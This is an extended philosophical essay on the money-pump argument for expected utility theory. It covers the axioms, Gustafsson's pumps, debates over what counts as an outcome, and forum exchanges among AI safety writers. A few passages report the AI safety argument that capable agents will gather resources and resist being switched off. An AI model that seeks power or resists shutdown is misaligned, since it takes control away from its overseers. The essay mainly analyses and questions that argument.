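# Background assumptions behind the money-pump argument for expected utility maximisation

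## What is the money-pump argument, and what does it take for granted?

A money-pump argument is an argument that some pattern of preferences is irrational because an agent with those preferences can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists use such arguments mainly to defend expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. On that theory, an agent ranks uncertain options by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

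Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" dates from a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. The closely related Dutch-book arguments concern beliefs: an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends at book length the claim that money-pump arguments support the whole of expected utility theory, one axiom at a time. AI safety researchers have used similar reasoning to predict how very capable artificial agents will behave.

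### Preferences, prospects and utility

The theory starts from an agent's preferences between pairs of options. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, it weakly prefers X to Y. If it also likes Y at least as much as X, it is indifferent between them; if not, it strictly prefers X to Y. From here on, "prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers".

A final outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. For a traveller who cares only about the destination, "a week in Rome" is a final outcome. For one who also cares about the company, that description is incomplete, and "a week in Rome with my sister" comes closer. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure prospect has only one possible outcome.

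A utility function u assigns a number to each final outcome. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o in X times u(o). An agent conforms to expected utility theory if, for some utility function u, the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. Suppose our traveller has u(Rome) = 1, u(Paris) = 0.7 and u(home) = 0. A coin toss between Rome and home has an expected utility of 0.5, so the traveller prefers a sure trip to Paris.

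The theory doesn't tie utility to money or pleasure, and a cautious agent can satisfy it. Suppose someone owns $10,000 and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A gamble with equal chances of doubling and halving that sum would leave them with $12,500 on average, but they are indifferent between taking it and declining it, because doubling their wealth raises its logarithm by as much as halving lowers it. The theory rules out caution about utility itself, beyond the caution already built into u.

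### The four axioms and the theorem

Restricted to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, expected utility theory follows from four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Offered a career in law or a career in music, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent; it never simply lacks a ranking.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
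- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery with some chance of X, and otherwise Z, to a lottery with the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z. If the traveller prefers Rome to Paris, she prefers a coin toss between Rome and home to a coin toss between Paris and home.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is good enough that the agent prefers it to Y, and some other lottery between them is bad enough that the agent prefers Y. Someone who prefers $100 to $1, and $1 to a broken leg, will give up the sure dollar for the $100 if the risk to the leg is small enough, and will keep the dollar if the risk is large enough.

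The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic result in 1944. In its modern form, the result is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents those preferences in the way just described. People often shorten the two names to "VNM", as in "VNM axioms" and "VNM agents".

The traveller example shows how the proof works. Rome is her best outcome, home her worst, and Paris lies between. She compares Paris with lotteries that give Rome with probability p and home otherwise. Continuity implies that she prefers some of these lotteries to Paris and prefers Paris to others, and Independence implies that each increase in p makes the lottery better. So there is a crossover point, say at p = 0.7, and Completeness implies that she must be indifferent between the lottery and Paris there. Without Completeness,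 there might be a range of probabilities over which she didn't rank the two. We can then set the utility of Paris at 0.7.

Now suppose she is offered a 40% chance of Paris and a 60% chance of home. Since she is indifferent between Paris and a 70% chance of Rome, she can replace Paris with that chance, which gives her a 28% chance of Rome (0.4 × 0.7). She therefore prefers the original prospect to a 25% chance of Rome. Every prospect can be reduced in this way to a single number, its expected utility, and Transitivity guarantees that the comparisons are consistent.

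The theorem is pure mathematics. It involves no trades, exploiters or losses, and it doesn't specify how an agent makes decisions. A commenter in a long forum thread about such agents compared the axioms to the Peano axioms of arithmetic, which nobody uses to do their taxes, because they constrain the structure of an agent's preferences without providing a procedure for choosing. It is also easy to read too much into the word "represent". Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting in January 2025 under the forum post *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, warned against conflating mere representability with stronger claims. He also asked why anyone should find Completeness self-evident and, less forcefully, asked the same about Continuity.

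If the axioms are not self-evident, a defender has to argue for them, and money pumps are the best-known way of doing so.

### The professor and the dean

Gustafsson sets the standard example in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The alternatives are contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because the extra prestige outweighs slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays $1,000 more than A, and when the difference is that large, the candidate cares more about salary than prestige. The candidate therefore prefers C to A, so the preferences form a cycle.

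The dean hints that C might be available, and the candidate pays him $20 to swap A for C. The dean then mentions B, which the candidate prefers to C, and collects another $20 for that swap. The candidate pays a third $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean is offering C again.

Preferences like these break Transitivity, and no utility function can represent them, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). They can arise in ordinary ways. In one of Gustafsson's cases, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and takes the less sugary cup whenever two cups taste the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. In another case, a devoted democrat prefers whatever the majority prefers. If a third of the people rank the options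 A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the democrat's preferences are cyclic too.

An agent that does not care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so Gustafsson replaces the loss of money with a more general notion, which he calls a souring. A souring of a prospect is a version of it that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Contract A minus $60 is a souring of contract A for anyone who wants the $60.

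In Gustafsson's formal version, only the last trade leaves the agent with a soured option: it gives up B for a soured A, which is A made slightly worse. For the agent to accept, it must still prefer the soured A to B. Gustafsson assumes that rationality requires some souring mild enough for this. If you prefer one thing to another, you prefer it by some margin, so you should still prefer it after it has been made worse, perhaps only slightly. Without that requirement, an agent could keep its circular preferences and escape the pump by never preferring a soured option to what it already has.

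The candidate also treats each offer as if no others would follow. A candidate who knew about all three offers could foresee the result of the third, take contract C and turn down the rest. Losing money to someone with better information need not mean anything is wrong with your preferences, so Gustafsson counts a pump as compelling only if the agent knows the whole decision problem in advance. He then constructs pumps that work on agents with foresight. A money pump in the strict sense is therefore a decision problem that the agent knows in advance and in which the agent still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

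### From one cycle to the whole theory

The candidate's case is an argument against circular preferences. To reach expected utility theory, Gustafsson needs a similar argument for each axiom. He has to describe a possible situation in which an agent that violates the axiom, but is otherwise rational, would pay for what it could have kept for free. The situation doesn't have to be real, so it doesn't matter whether any such dean exists.

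Gustafsson's money pump for Completeness assumes none of the other axioms. His argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, his argument for Independence assumes Completeness and Transitivity, and his argument for Continuity, which he describes as only almost a money-pump argument, assumes all the others. So if an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the Completeness pump, the arguments for the other axioms, at least as Gustafsson constructs them, don't apply to that agent either.

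The Completeness pump also relies on an assumption called Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it passed up earlier. In a forum reply to a critic, Gustafsson described his case as having two parts, a pump that relies on this premise and a separate defence of the premise. Decision-Tree Separability is not one of the four axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof does not use it.

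People who argue about "the assumptions of expected utility theory" may therefore be arguing about different things. They may mean the axioms, from which the theorem follows. They may mean the premises of the money pumps, such as Decision-Tree Separability or the existence of mild enough sourings, which somebody could reject while accepting the theorem. Or they may mean the conditions that a person, company or computer program has to meet before the theorem applies to it, such as having one reasonably stable set of preferences rather than a changing collection of them.

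The forum thread with the Peano comparison contains an example of this confusion. The thread follows a post of 30 December 2024, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, by Anna Salamon, who has helped to run the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. In it she listed several assumptions behind the VNM theorem that she suspected are not always good enough approximations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, answered that the axioms rely on only one of them, Independence. Salamon replied that she meant the assumptions under which she had always pictured the theorem applying to the real world. Habryka was right about the axioms, but her list still holds as a set of conditions for applying them.

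### Should satisfy, or will satisfy

Gustafsson defends the normative version of the argument, which concludes that an agent that violates the axioms has preferences it rationally ought not to have. Many writers on AI safety instead conclude that sufficiently capable agents will in fact come to satisfy the axioms, which is the predictive version. They usually cite theorems showing that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They then argue that sufficiently advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies, and so will be representable as maximising expected utility. From there, it seems easy to infer that these agents will gather resources and resist being switched off.

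The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem linking dominated strategies to failures of expected utility maximisation in the way just described. Thornley examined the results cited under that name, including the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem, Cox's theorem and the Dutch-book arguments, and found that none of them fits the definition. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects axioms with utility functions and does not involve exploitation. Dutch-book arguments involve exploitation, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Money-pump arguments come closest, but their conclusions are not theorems because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

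Some readers thought this pedantic. One compared it to telling people who discuss impossibility theorems in voting that those are not real theorems. The objection may be fair as a complaint about labels. One could state the premises of a money pump as hypotheses and prove a theorem from them, but someone would then have to show that the hypotheses are true of the agents in question, which Thornley found nobody had done.

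The two versions also need different kinds of support. On the normative version, a possible loss is evidence of a defect in the agent's preferences, even if the agent never suffers it. The predictive version needs something that pushes real agents towards the axioms. They might lose so much that they drop out, be trained away from exploitable behaviour, or notice the danger and rewrite themselves. In the same forum exchange, Gustafsson dismissed one line of objection by remarking that lots of people may be irrational. That is a reasonable defence of a norm, but it doesn't support a prediction, because a large population of capable agents that violate the axioms and get along fine would count against the prediction.

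Salamon uses "VNM agent" to mean an entity that has a fixed utility function and forever picks the option with the highest expected utility, unless something interferes with its physical circuitry. This is more demanding than anything in the theorem, which concerns an agent's preferences at a single time. Someone could satisfy all four axioms on Monday and satisfy them again on Tuesday with a different utility function.

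### The premises behind the pump

Several premises do their work inside the pumps themselves. Gustafsson states most of them openly.

- Final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and there are limits on how far the agent may redescribe them to make a loss disappear.
- Whenever the agent prefers one prospect to another, it also prefers some slightly soured version of the first to the second.
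- The agent could face the relevant series of choices, whether an exploiter arranges them or they come about in some other way.
- The agent knows the whole decision problem in advance, and no exploiter knows anything about it that the agent does not.
- The agent's preferences stay the same from the first choice to the last.
- The agent will choose rationally at later points and trusts itself to do so, at least at those points it can reach without having already chosen irrationally.
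- Decision-Tree Separability holds, so that refused offers, earlier plans and branches the agent can no longer reach have no bearing on what it is rational to do next.
- The agent has the time, memory and computing power to compare the prospects and to reason back from the last choice to the first.

Salamon asks what must be true of a mind and its surroundings before it makes sense for that mind to choose purely by the expected external results of its choices. She draws a comparison with a physics problem that assumes a frictionless plane. The answer is correct under that assumption but may still be a poor guide to how a sledge moves on gravel.

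Her first assumption is that nothing outside the agent rewards it for running its mind one way rather than another, which she divides into three parts. First, the agent can choose whatever it likes without losing control of its own hardware, unlike a ruler who is ousted for unpopular policies or a dieter whose resolve gives out. Second, keeping that control takes no resources, unlike at a company that hires brilliant young scientists and must pay heavily if it also wants to be sure they won't disrupt its goals. Third, the agent can't gain resources by changing who it is, for example by making friends and adopting the ethics they would like it to have.

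Her second assumption is Independence, the only one on her list that is also an axiom. As a contrast, she suggests a mind made up of many small agents that will stay together only if the whole respects something like fairness among them. She cites the researcher Scott Garrabrant's work for the idea that the best ways of doing this may violate Independence.

The third assumption, which she credits to the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that the agent cares only about the external world and not about the process by which it decides. The fourth is that the agent has accurate reference to that world, meaning it can aim its choices at real things outside itself, reliably and without effort. She contrasts this with a view of ethics as a set of corrections for predictable errors in people's mental maps. On that view, you should be honest with other people partly because there is more to them than you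 know, and they may benefit from your honesty in ways you would not foresee. She adds that it is hard to build a mind that can aim even at something as plain as diamonds.

Another commenter in the thread argued that money-pump arguments have some force, but that they describe only one of several pressures on the shape of a mind. The most obvious of the others is limited computing power. The commenter also mentioned the need for an agent to be partly updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before its observations came in, and the possibility that an agent with firm moral rules or virtues is easier to cooperate with. On this view, the expected utility maximiser is what you get if you assume none of these other pressures exist. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, went further in the same discussion and suggested that the stronger pressures come from being part of something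 bigger, or from being composed of parts.

On this view, the size of the loss matters. Each full cycle of trades with the dean costs the candidate $60. Suppose the way of thinking behind the circular preferences also earns the candidate $100 over the same period, because colleagues like dealing with someone who thinks that way. The candidate then has no overall reason to change, unless they can give up the circular preferences and keep the $100. A defender of expected utility theory may answer that the candidate usually can, or that the description of the final outcomes should have included colleagues' goodwill from the start.

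## What counts as an outcome, and may the agent care about how it decides?

The candidate in the dean's office ends up with contract A and $60 less. Calling that a loss assumes that contract A is the same at the end of the meeting as at the start. But a final outcome includes everything the candidate cares about, and the candidate might care how they got the job. A professorship accepted straight away and one bought back after two detours could then be different outcomes. In that case the candidate never got back to A, so they didn't pay for something they could have kept for free.

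The argument needs outcomes coarse enough that the same outcome can occur at more than one point in a series of choices.

### The escape

The difficulty is easiest to see in what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, which works on agents with foresight. The agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An exploiter offers a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

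The agent knows all this and reasons backwards. At the third offer it would swap A for C, so refusing the second offer would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with B. The agent prefers the soured A to B, so it accepts the first offer and ends up with a worse version of what it already had.

Now suppose the agent also minds being exploited. It still ordinarily prefers a soured A to B, but it prefers B to "a soured A when I could have kept A for free". Accepting the first offer would leave it with that outcome, so it refuses, takes B at the second offer and pays nothing. The pump fails even though the agent's preferences among plain A, B and C are still circular. The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out this escape in 1986.

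### If anything can count as an outcome

The trouble with this escape is that anyone can use it. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem cyclic, but Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, though not if it were Rome. Splitting "home" into two outcomes removes the cycle. His ranking, from best to worst, is now home when the alternative is Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home when the alternative is mountaineering.

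Any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes can be described in enough detail. Suppose each outcome is a pair (x, M), where x is the thing chosen and M is the menu it came from. Let u(x, M) = 1 if the agent would pick x from M, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises u whatever it chooses. No outcome appears on two menus, so no two of its choices can conflict. For a series of choices, the whole history takes the place of the menu, so a candidate who hands the dean $20 three times gets a utility of 1 for doing so.

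The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1975 that without constraints on outcomes the theory is empty, both as a description of behaviour and as a norm. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the complaint and find a related fault even in sensible redescriptions. Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who takes the medium slice of cake when there are three sizes, and the small slice when there are only small and medium. This breaks a basic condition on choice, that if medium is the best of the three, it should still be the best once the large slice has gone. If we include in each option what the guest leaves for the other person, the two situations have no option in common, so the condition does not apply. Baccelli and Mongin think this rescues the condition too easily, and they want a redescription from which the guest's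 choices follow.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is less worried. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, he accepts that no behaviour taken alone can conflict with the theory, but replies that the same is true of many respectable scientific theories, which we test together with other things we know. For example, we can safely assume that players in the world chess tournament want to win and can see the board, and given those assumptions, many moves would count against the theory.

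I think that answer is good enough for someone who wants to explain behaviour, but it requires independent evidence about what the agent wants. It helps Gustafsson less, because he wants to say that circular preferences are irrational even in an agent that sincerely reports minding the detour, so he needs a rule about which differences between outcomes count.

### Which differences count?

Broome's principle of individuation by justifiers treats two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to mind looking like a coward, staying at home counts as two outcomes and his preferences don't form a cycle. Otherwise, it counts as one outcome and his preferences are circular.

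The axioms alone can't settle what counts as an outcome. Broome concluded that they cannot constrain anyone's actual choices unless reason also constrains particular desires. This is a problem for a follower of Hume who thinks that any consistent set of desires is rationally acceptable. Mamou resists the conclusion, arguing that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures what matters to the agent, and doesn't address whether that description is legitimate.

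James Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about cowardice. If Maurice had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, then a concern about cowardice that someone else invents for him is no defence. Baccelli and Mongin like this kind of rule best of those they consider. It treats outcomes as different if the agent actually has a preference between them, though they admit that such preferences can be hard to discover. But a defender of money pumps can't use this rule, because an agent that really minds paying for what it could have kept would pass Dreier's test and escape the pump.

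Under Gustafsson's own rule, the principle of individuation by rational indifference, two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. This rule usually agrees with Broome's, except when two outcomes are so unlike each other that a rational agent must neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would absurdly treat such outcomes as a single outcome, since no preference between them is rational, but Gustafsson's treats them as different.

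His coffee drinker can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, yet one is not the same as three. This is a contradiction, because identity is transitive. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, by comparing each with the third, since one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not. Rationality therefore doesn't require indifference between them. This saves the rule from contradiction, but it means that a drinker may treat two cups that taste exactly alike as different outcomes.

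The rule matters more when it merges outcomes that had been counted as separate. Suppose Maurice, with his four outcomes, also prefers mountaineering to "home when the alternative is Rome". His preferences are cyclic again, but nobody could exploit them, because no one can offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. Gustafsson's answer is that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such. "Home when the alternative is Rome" is then the same outcome as "home without being a coward". He could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, perhaps if he had climbed the same mountain the week before, so an exploiter could pump him after all.

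Gustafsson thinks the extra preference that let the agent escape the Upfront Money Pump is irrational, because a lost opportunity to keep A is a sunk cost. One might object that nothing is sunk yet when the first offer arrives. He replies that once the agent has refused that offer, nobody can make it pay for A any more, so it would go back to its ordinary preferences and take B. Since the agent can foresee that it would not keep A anyway, it has no reason to mind giving A up.

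I think this is the weakest step in his treatment of outcomes. He discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. The coin lands heads, for Abbie, and now she prefers giving the treat to Abbie. Gustafsson allows this, because a treat that Abbie wins fairly is a different outcome from one she gets unfairly. But the win is fair because the coin could have landed the other way. That is a fact about a branch the mother can no longer reach, just like the fact that the agent could have kept A. The difference is that Gustafsson thinks fairness is worth caring about and lost opportunities are not. He acknowledges that restricting preferences in this way departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory.

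### Honest money and kept promises

Fairness to the children is a preference about process, and such preferences are common. Suppose a trader turns down $50 for telling a lie but accepts $50 for mending a fence. If outcomes include only her wealth, she prefers nothing to $50 in the first case and $50 to nothing in the second. If they also include how she got the money, her choices are consistent. Similarly, if she has promised to sell her bicycle to a neighbour for $100 and a stranger then offers $120, she can prefer "$100 and a kept promise" to "$120 and a broken promise" without violating any axiom.

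Gustafsson's rule should allow both distinctions. He denies that merely having adopted a plan gives you a reason to stick to it, but a promise is more than a private plan because the neighbour is relying on it.

Preferences like these don't protect her from money pumps in general. If she also has circular preferences among three bicycles, an exploiter can honestly offer her trades that involve no broken promises, and she will lose money in the usual way. Her scruples explain only the choices that come from them, so they don't excuse her circular preferences.

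Steven Byrnes, whom Salamon credits with raising process preferences, makes a more general point in the discussion under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*. He writes that if his preferences were only about the state of the world in the distant future, exploitation arguments would show that he should satisfy the axioms. If they aren't, someone can tell him that his behaviour is exploitable and he can reply, "OK, but I still want to behave that way".

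Suppose an agent cares only about the distant future, specifically whether a valley will be forest, farmland or a lake in the year 2100, and how much money will then be in a fund for its upkeep. Suppose also that its preferences among the three are circular. All the trading happens before 2100, and a forest in 2100 is the same outcome however the agent arrived at it. If the agent trades from forest through the other two and back to forest, and the fund is smaller as a result, it has lost by its own standards. It can't defend the trades by saying it cares about the route, because by stipulation it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to nearer dates, for example to an agent that cares only about its bank balance this evening, provided the trading stops this afternoon.

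Another commenter in the thread gave an example that shows how much depends on the stipulation. The commenter would not pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back, "unless I really like driving in taxis", in which case the commenter would be paying for two enjoyable rides.

Byrnes adds that if the utility function can cover anything, the claim that he should have one is true but trivial. It doesn't lead to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. That idea does apply to agents that care about the future, and he expects humans and advanced AI systems to care about it to some extent. But they may also care about other things, such as following norms or being helpful, and those concerns could override the incentive to seek resources. He has seen no good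 argument that a weak concern for the distant future must eliminate all other concerns as a mind gets smarter.

### The exchange between Salamon and Habryka

Habryka replied that everything on Salamon's list except Independence seemed to him "totally compatible" with the axioms. An agent that cares about its own decision process, or about what it takes to keep control of its mind, can include those things in its utility function. A comment on the same side added that people wrongly imagine a specific kind of mental machinery. According to the comment, the test is roughly whether anyone can exploit you. If nobody can, some utility function fits your behaviour, though it may be enormously complicated and unknown to everyone, including you.

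Salamon asked whether he meant that outcomes could include parts of how the agent works internally. She granted that one can always describe outcomes this way. For example, one could say that a couple who insist on fairness between themselves satisfy Independence and care about a fair process. But she found it more natural to say that they violate Independence. She wanted the theorem to apply to the world under descriptions that are not "Grue-like".

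The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Similarly, the function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does fits all the evidence but is useless for prediction.

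Habryka is right that the axioms permit these concerns. But the more he puts into the outcomes, the less his check can find. Another commenter pointed out that the claim that nobody can exploit you already relies on some view of what counts as a consequence. You can't be rationally required to adopt someone else's view merely to avoid losses that only matter on that view.

But Salamon's complaint is much weaker when applied to the trader. "Money honestly earned" is an ordinary description, and it lets you predict what she will do the next time someone offers to pay her for a lie.

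### Schwarz's critique

An agent also faces a technical limit on what it can put into its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to an agent that ranks every lottery between outcomes. Schwarz considers two of the mother's outcomes, giving the treat directly to Abbie and giving it directly to Ben. If she cares about fairness, both outcomes include the fact that chance played no role. A lottery between them would have to produce by chance a result that didn't come about by chance, which is impossible. We can hardly expect her to rank such a lottery against other things. If she doesn't, she technically violates Completeness, but no exploiter can profit from this because nobody can offer her the lottery.

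A preference about the decision itself can cause even more trouble. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concerns someone deciding whether to bang their head against a wall. They want above all not to maximise expected utility and, less strongly, to avoid pain. Suppose satisfying the first desire has a value of 2 and satisfying the second has a value of 1. If only banging maximised expected utility, it would satisfy neither desire and score 0, while refraining would satisfy both and score 3. If only refraining maximised it, refraining would score 1 and banging would score 2. If both maximised it, banging would score 0 and refraining would score 1, so they wouldn't be tied. Each case contradicts itself, so although most concerns about process can go into the utility function, this one can't be included consistently.

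In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022), Schwarz applies these worries to the money-pump argument. He thinks that the argument, as it stands, can't support expected utility maximisation as a general rule that holds whatever the agent cares about. Its first half, the theorem, presupposes preferences over lotteries that may be impossible. Its second half presupposes decision problems in which the same outcome occurs at several points, and these may also be impossible if the agent cares about how it has chosen.

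Schwarz then sketches a repair. Decision theorists often test a general rule on an agent who cares only about money, and reject the rule for everyone if it fails there. He proposes doing the same here, with an agent that is indifferent between any two worlds in which it is equally rich and always prefers to be richer. A thousand dollars is then the same outcome however the agent came by it, so outcomes recur and the lotteries make sense. The agent ranks definite sums by size, so the dean's cycle can't arise, but its preferences among gambles might still violate the axioms. If they do, a money pump can cost it money it could have kept. Since money is all it wants, this agent should maximise expected utility.

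The last step extends the conclusion from this agent to all agents. The correct general rule must agree with expected utility maximisation for agents that care only about money, and Schwarz thinks expected utility maximisation is plausibly the simplest rule that does. He presents this as an inference to a good explanation and admits that it is not a proof. A more complicated rule could treat agents that care only about money the same way but treat the mother differently. He also only hopes that the utility function derived from the agent's gambles correctly measures its desires.

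Even if the repair succeeds, it gives nobody a reason to care only about money. The trader could accept Schwarz's conclusion and still turn down the $50 for lying, because earning an honest living is one of her goals. She wants different things from the money-lover but does not reject expected utility theory.

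## Must there be someone to exploit the agent, and what must the trades be like?

Even an agent that wants only money loses none until someone or something presents it with the right choices. The dean had to hold all three contracts, offer them in the right order and name prices the candidate would pay. Few markets meet these conditions. How much that matters depends on whether the aim is to show that the candidate is irrational or to predict that agents like the candidate will change.

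### A price for every preference

The dean's scheme works only if there is a price that the candidate will pay. Gustafsson guarantees one by requiring that whenever an agent prefers one option to another, the agent also prefers some slightly worse version of the first option to the second. He calls this requirement Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Despite the name, it is separate from the Continuity axiom.

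The smallest coin is a cent, so if the candidate prefers A to B by less than a cent's worth, the dean can't charge a low enough price. Gustafsson suggests that the dean instead offer A, with a small chance of losing a cent, in exchange for B. If the chance is one in a thousand, the dean makes an average of one cent per thousand swaps and risks nothing. That may be enough to show that the candidate is irrational, but nobody would change their preferences to avoid so small a loss.

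The remedy doesn't work on a trader who puts money strictly first. She takes the cheapest bicycle on offer and lets her circular tastes decide only between bicycles at the same price. She will keep swapping round the circle for free, but she won't accept even a tiny chance of losing a cent. No souring is mild enough for her to accept, so nobody can pump her, unless there is something she cares about even less than bicycles, such as a minute of her time. Gustafsson would have to say that a preference with no margin is irrational. That may be right, but it is a separate claim, and her immunity to exploiters doesn't support it.

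### Fixed preferences and equal knowledge

Suppose someone pays $20 on Monday to swap contract A for contract B, changes their mind, and pays $20 on Friday to swap back. They have paid $40 to end up where they started, yet their preferences on each day may satisfy every axiom. Because a loss caused by a change of mind is not evidence against anyone's preferences, Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout the series of choices.

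Several critics, including Robert Nozick, objected that agents must be free to revise their preferences. Gustafsson agrees that they may, but he says the argument has succeeded if the candidate has to give up the circular preferences to escape the dean.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defended exploitable agents by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't call either player irrational, so Hedden argues that we shouldn't call a person irrational when their earlier and later selves together do badly. Gustafsson replies that the two players do badly because they want different things. The candidate at the first offer and the candidate at the third want the same things, and the later one knows exactly what the earlier one did. If they still can't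 coordinate, the likely cause is the set of preferences they share.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, also rule out exploiters with inside information. The condition is fair to the agent, but it excludes many of the ways people lose money to each other, such as buying a painting that only the dealer knows is forged. Losses from fraud don't support the prediction that agents will become consistent because exploiters take money from those who aren't, since fraud doesn't usually depend on the victim having inconsistent preferences.

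### Schick's objection to the third trade

When the dean makes his third offer, the candidate holds contract B and has already paid $40. The story assumes that the candidate will now pay $20 to swap B for A, because that swap would have been worth $20 on its own. Schick objected in 1986 that this doesn't follow. Somebody who would pay $3 for one ice cream need not be willing to pay $9 for three. Similarly, the candidate might pay $20 for any one of the swaps but not $60 for all three, since together they exchange A for A, which is worth nothing. The candidate can foresee this and may value the third swap less because of the first two.

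If the candidate refuses the last swap, they keep B and are $40 down, which is a poor result for someone who began with A and prefers A to B. But no one has pumped them in the strict sense, since they never had the chance to keep B for free. In Gustafsson's version, where only the last swap costs money, they would have paid nothing.

Unlike ice creams, though, contracts don't accumulate in these trades. At the third offer the candidate has one contract, just as at the start, and differs only in having less money and a history of swaps. If having less money explains the refusal, the dean can charge just a cent a swap, and that explanation no longer works. If the history explains it, the candidate cares about having been round the cycle, which Gustafsson treats as concern for a sunk cost.

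His Upfront Money Pump also avoids this form of the problem, because the agent accepts the first offer and so no earlier trade could have changed that offer's value. A defender of Schick has to redescribe the outcomes instead.

The objection regains some force when the sums get large. Gustafsson extends the upfront pump so that the agent pays more than $1,000,000 for what it already had. The exploiter prepares a long list of offers, each of which the agent prefers to the next. Reasoning back from the end of the list, the agent accepts the first offer, which is ruinous. If the agent loses one cent per circle of three offers, the list needs about 300 million entries. Gustafsson states that the agent's preferences must also stay the same when every option is made better or worse by the same sum. A candidate on $5,000 a year is unlikely to rank the three contracts the same way after losing a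 million dollars. This doesn't matter for the normative version of the argument, because Gustafsson, following a point Schick himself makes, holds that any payment is enough to reveal the fault. But a prediction that exploitable agents will go broke does require the large sums.

### Does the dean have to exist?

On the normative version of the argument, the exploiter doesn't have to exist. Gustafsson relies on the principle that if a combination of preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out that combination in every situation. He thinks that whether you are rational can't depend on luck. Two candidates with the same circular preferences are equally irrational, even if one has an honest dean who wouldn't exploit them.

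This answers both the complaint that money pumps are rare and Derek Parfit's observation that circular preferences may have good effects. An eccentric who gave prizes for circular preferences would make them profitable but not rational, because the principle concerns being forced into irrational choices, not becoming poorer.

The situation does have to be possible, and Gustafsson admits that this is a substantial assumption. Many people have circular preferences about whole populations. They prefer a large and very happy population to a much bigger one in which every life is barely worth living. They prefer that bigger population to one with the same members, in which the original people are very happy and the rest are slightly worse off than before. And they prefer this third population to the first, since it only adds lives worth living. Suppose that a person could have come into existence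 only through their actual causal history. Then the same extra people could not appear on different branches of a decision tree, and no exploiter, however powerful, could offer the trades. Gustafsson rejects this view of identity because it treats the start of a life so differently from the end. It would be implausible to say that a person could have died in only one way.

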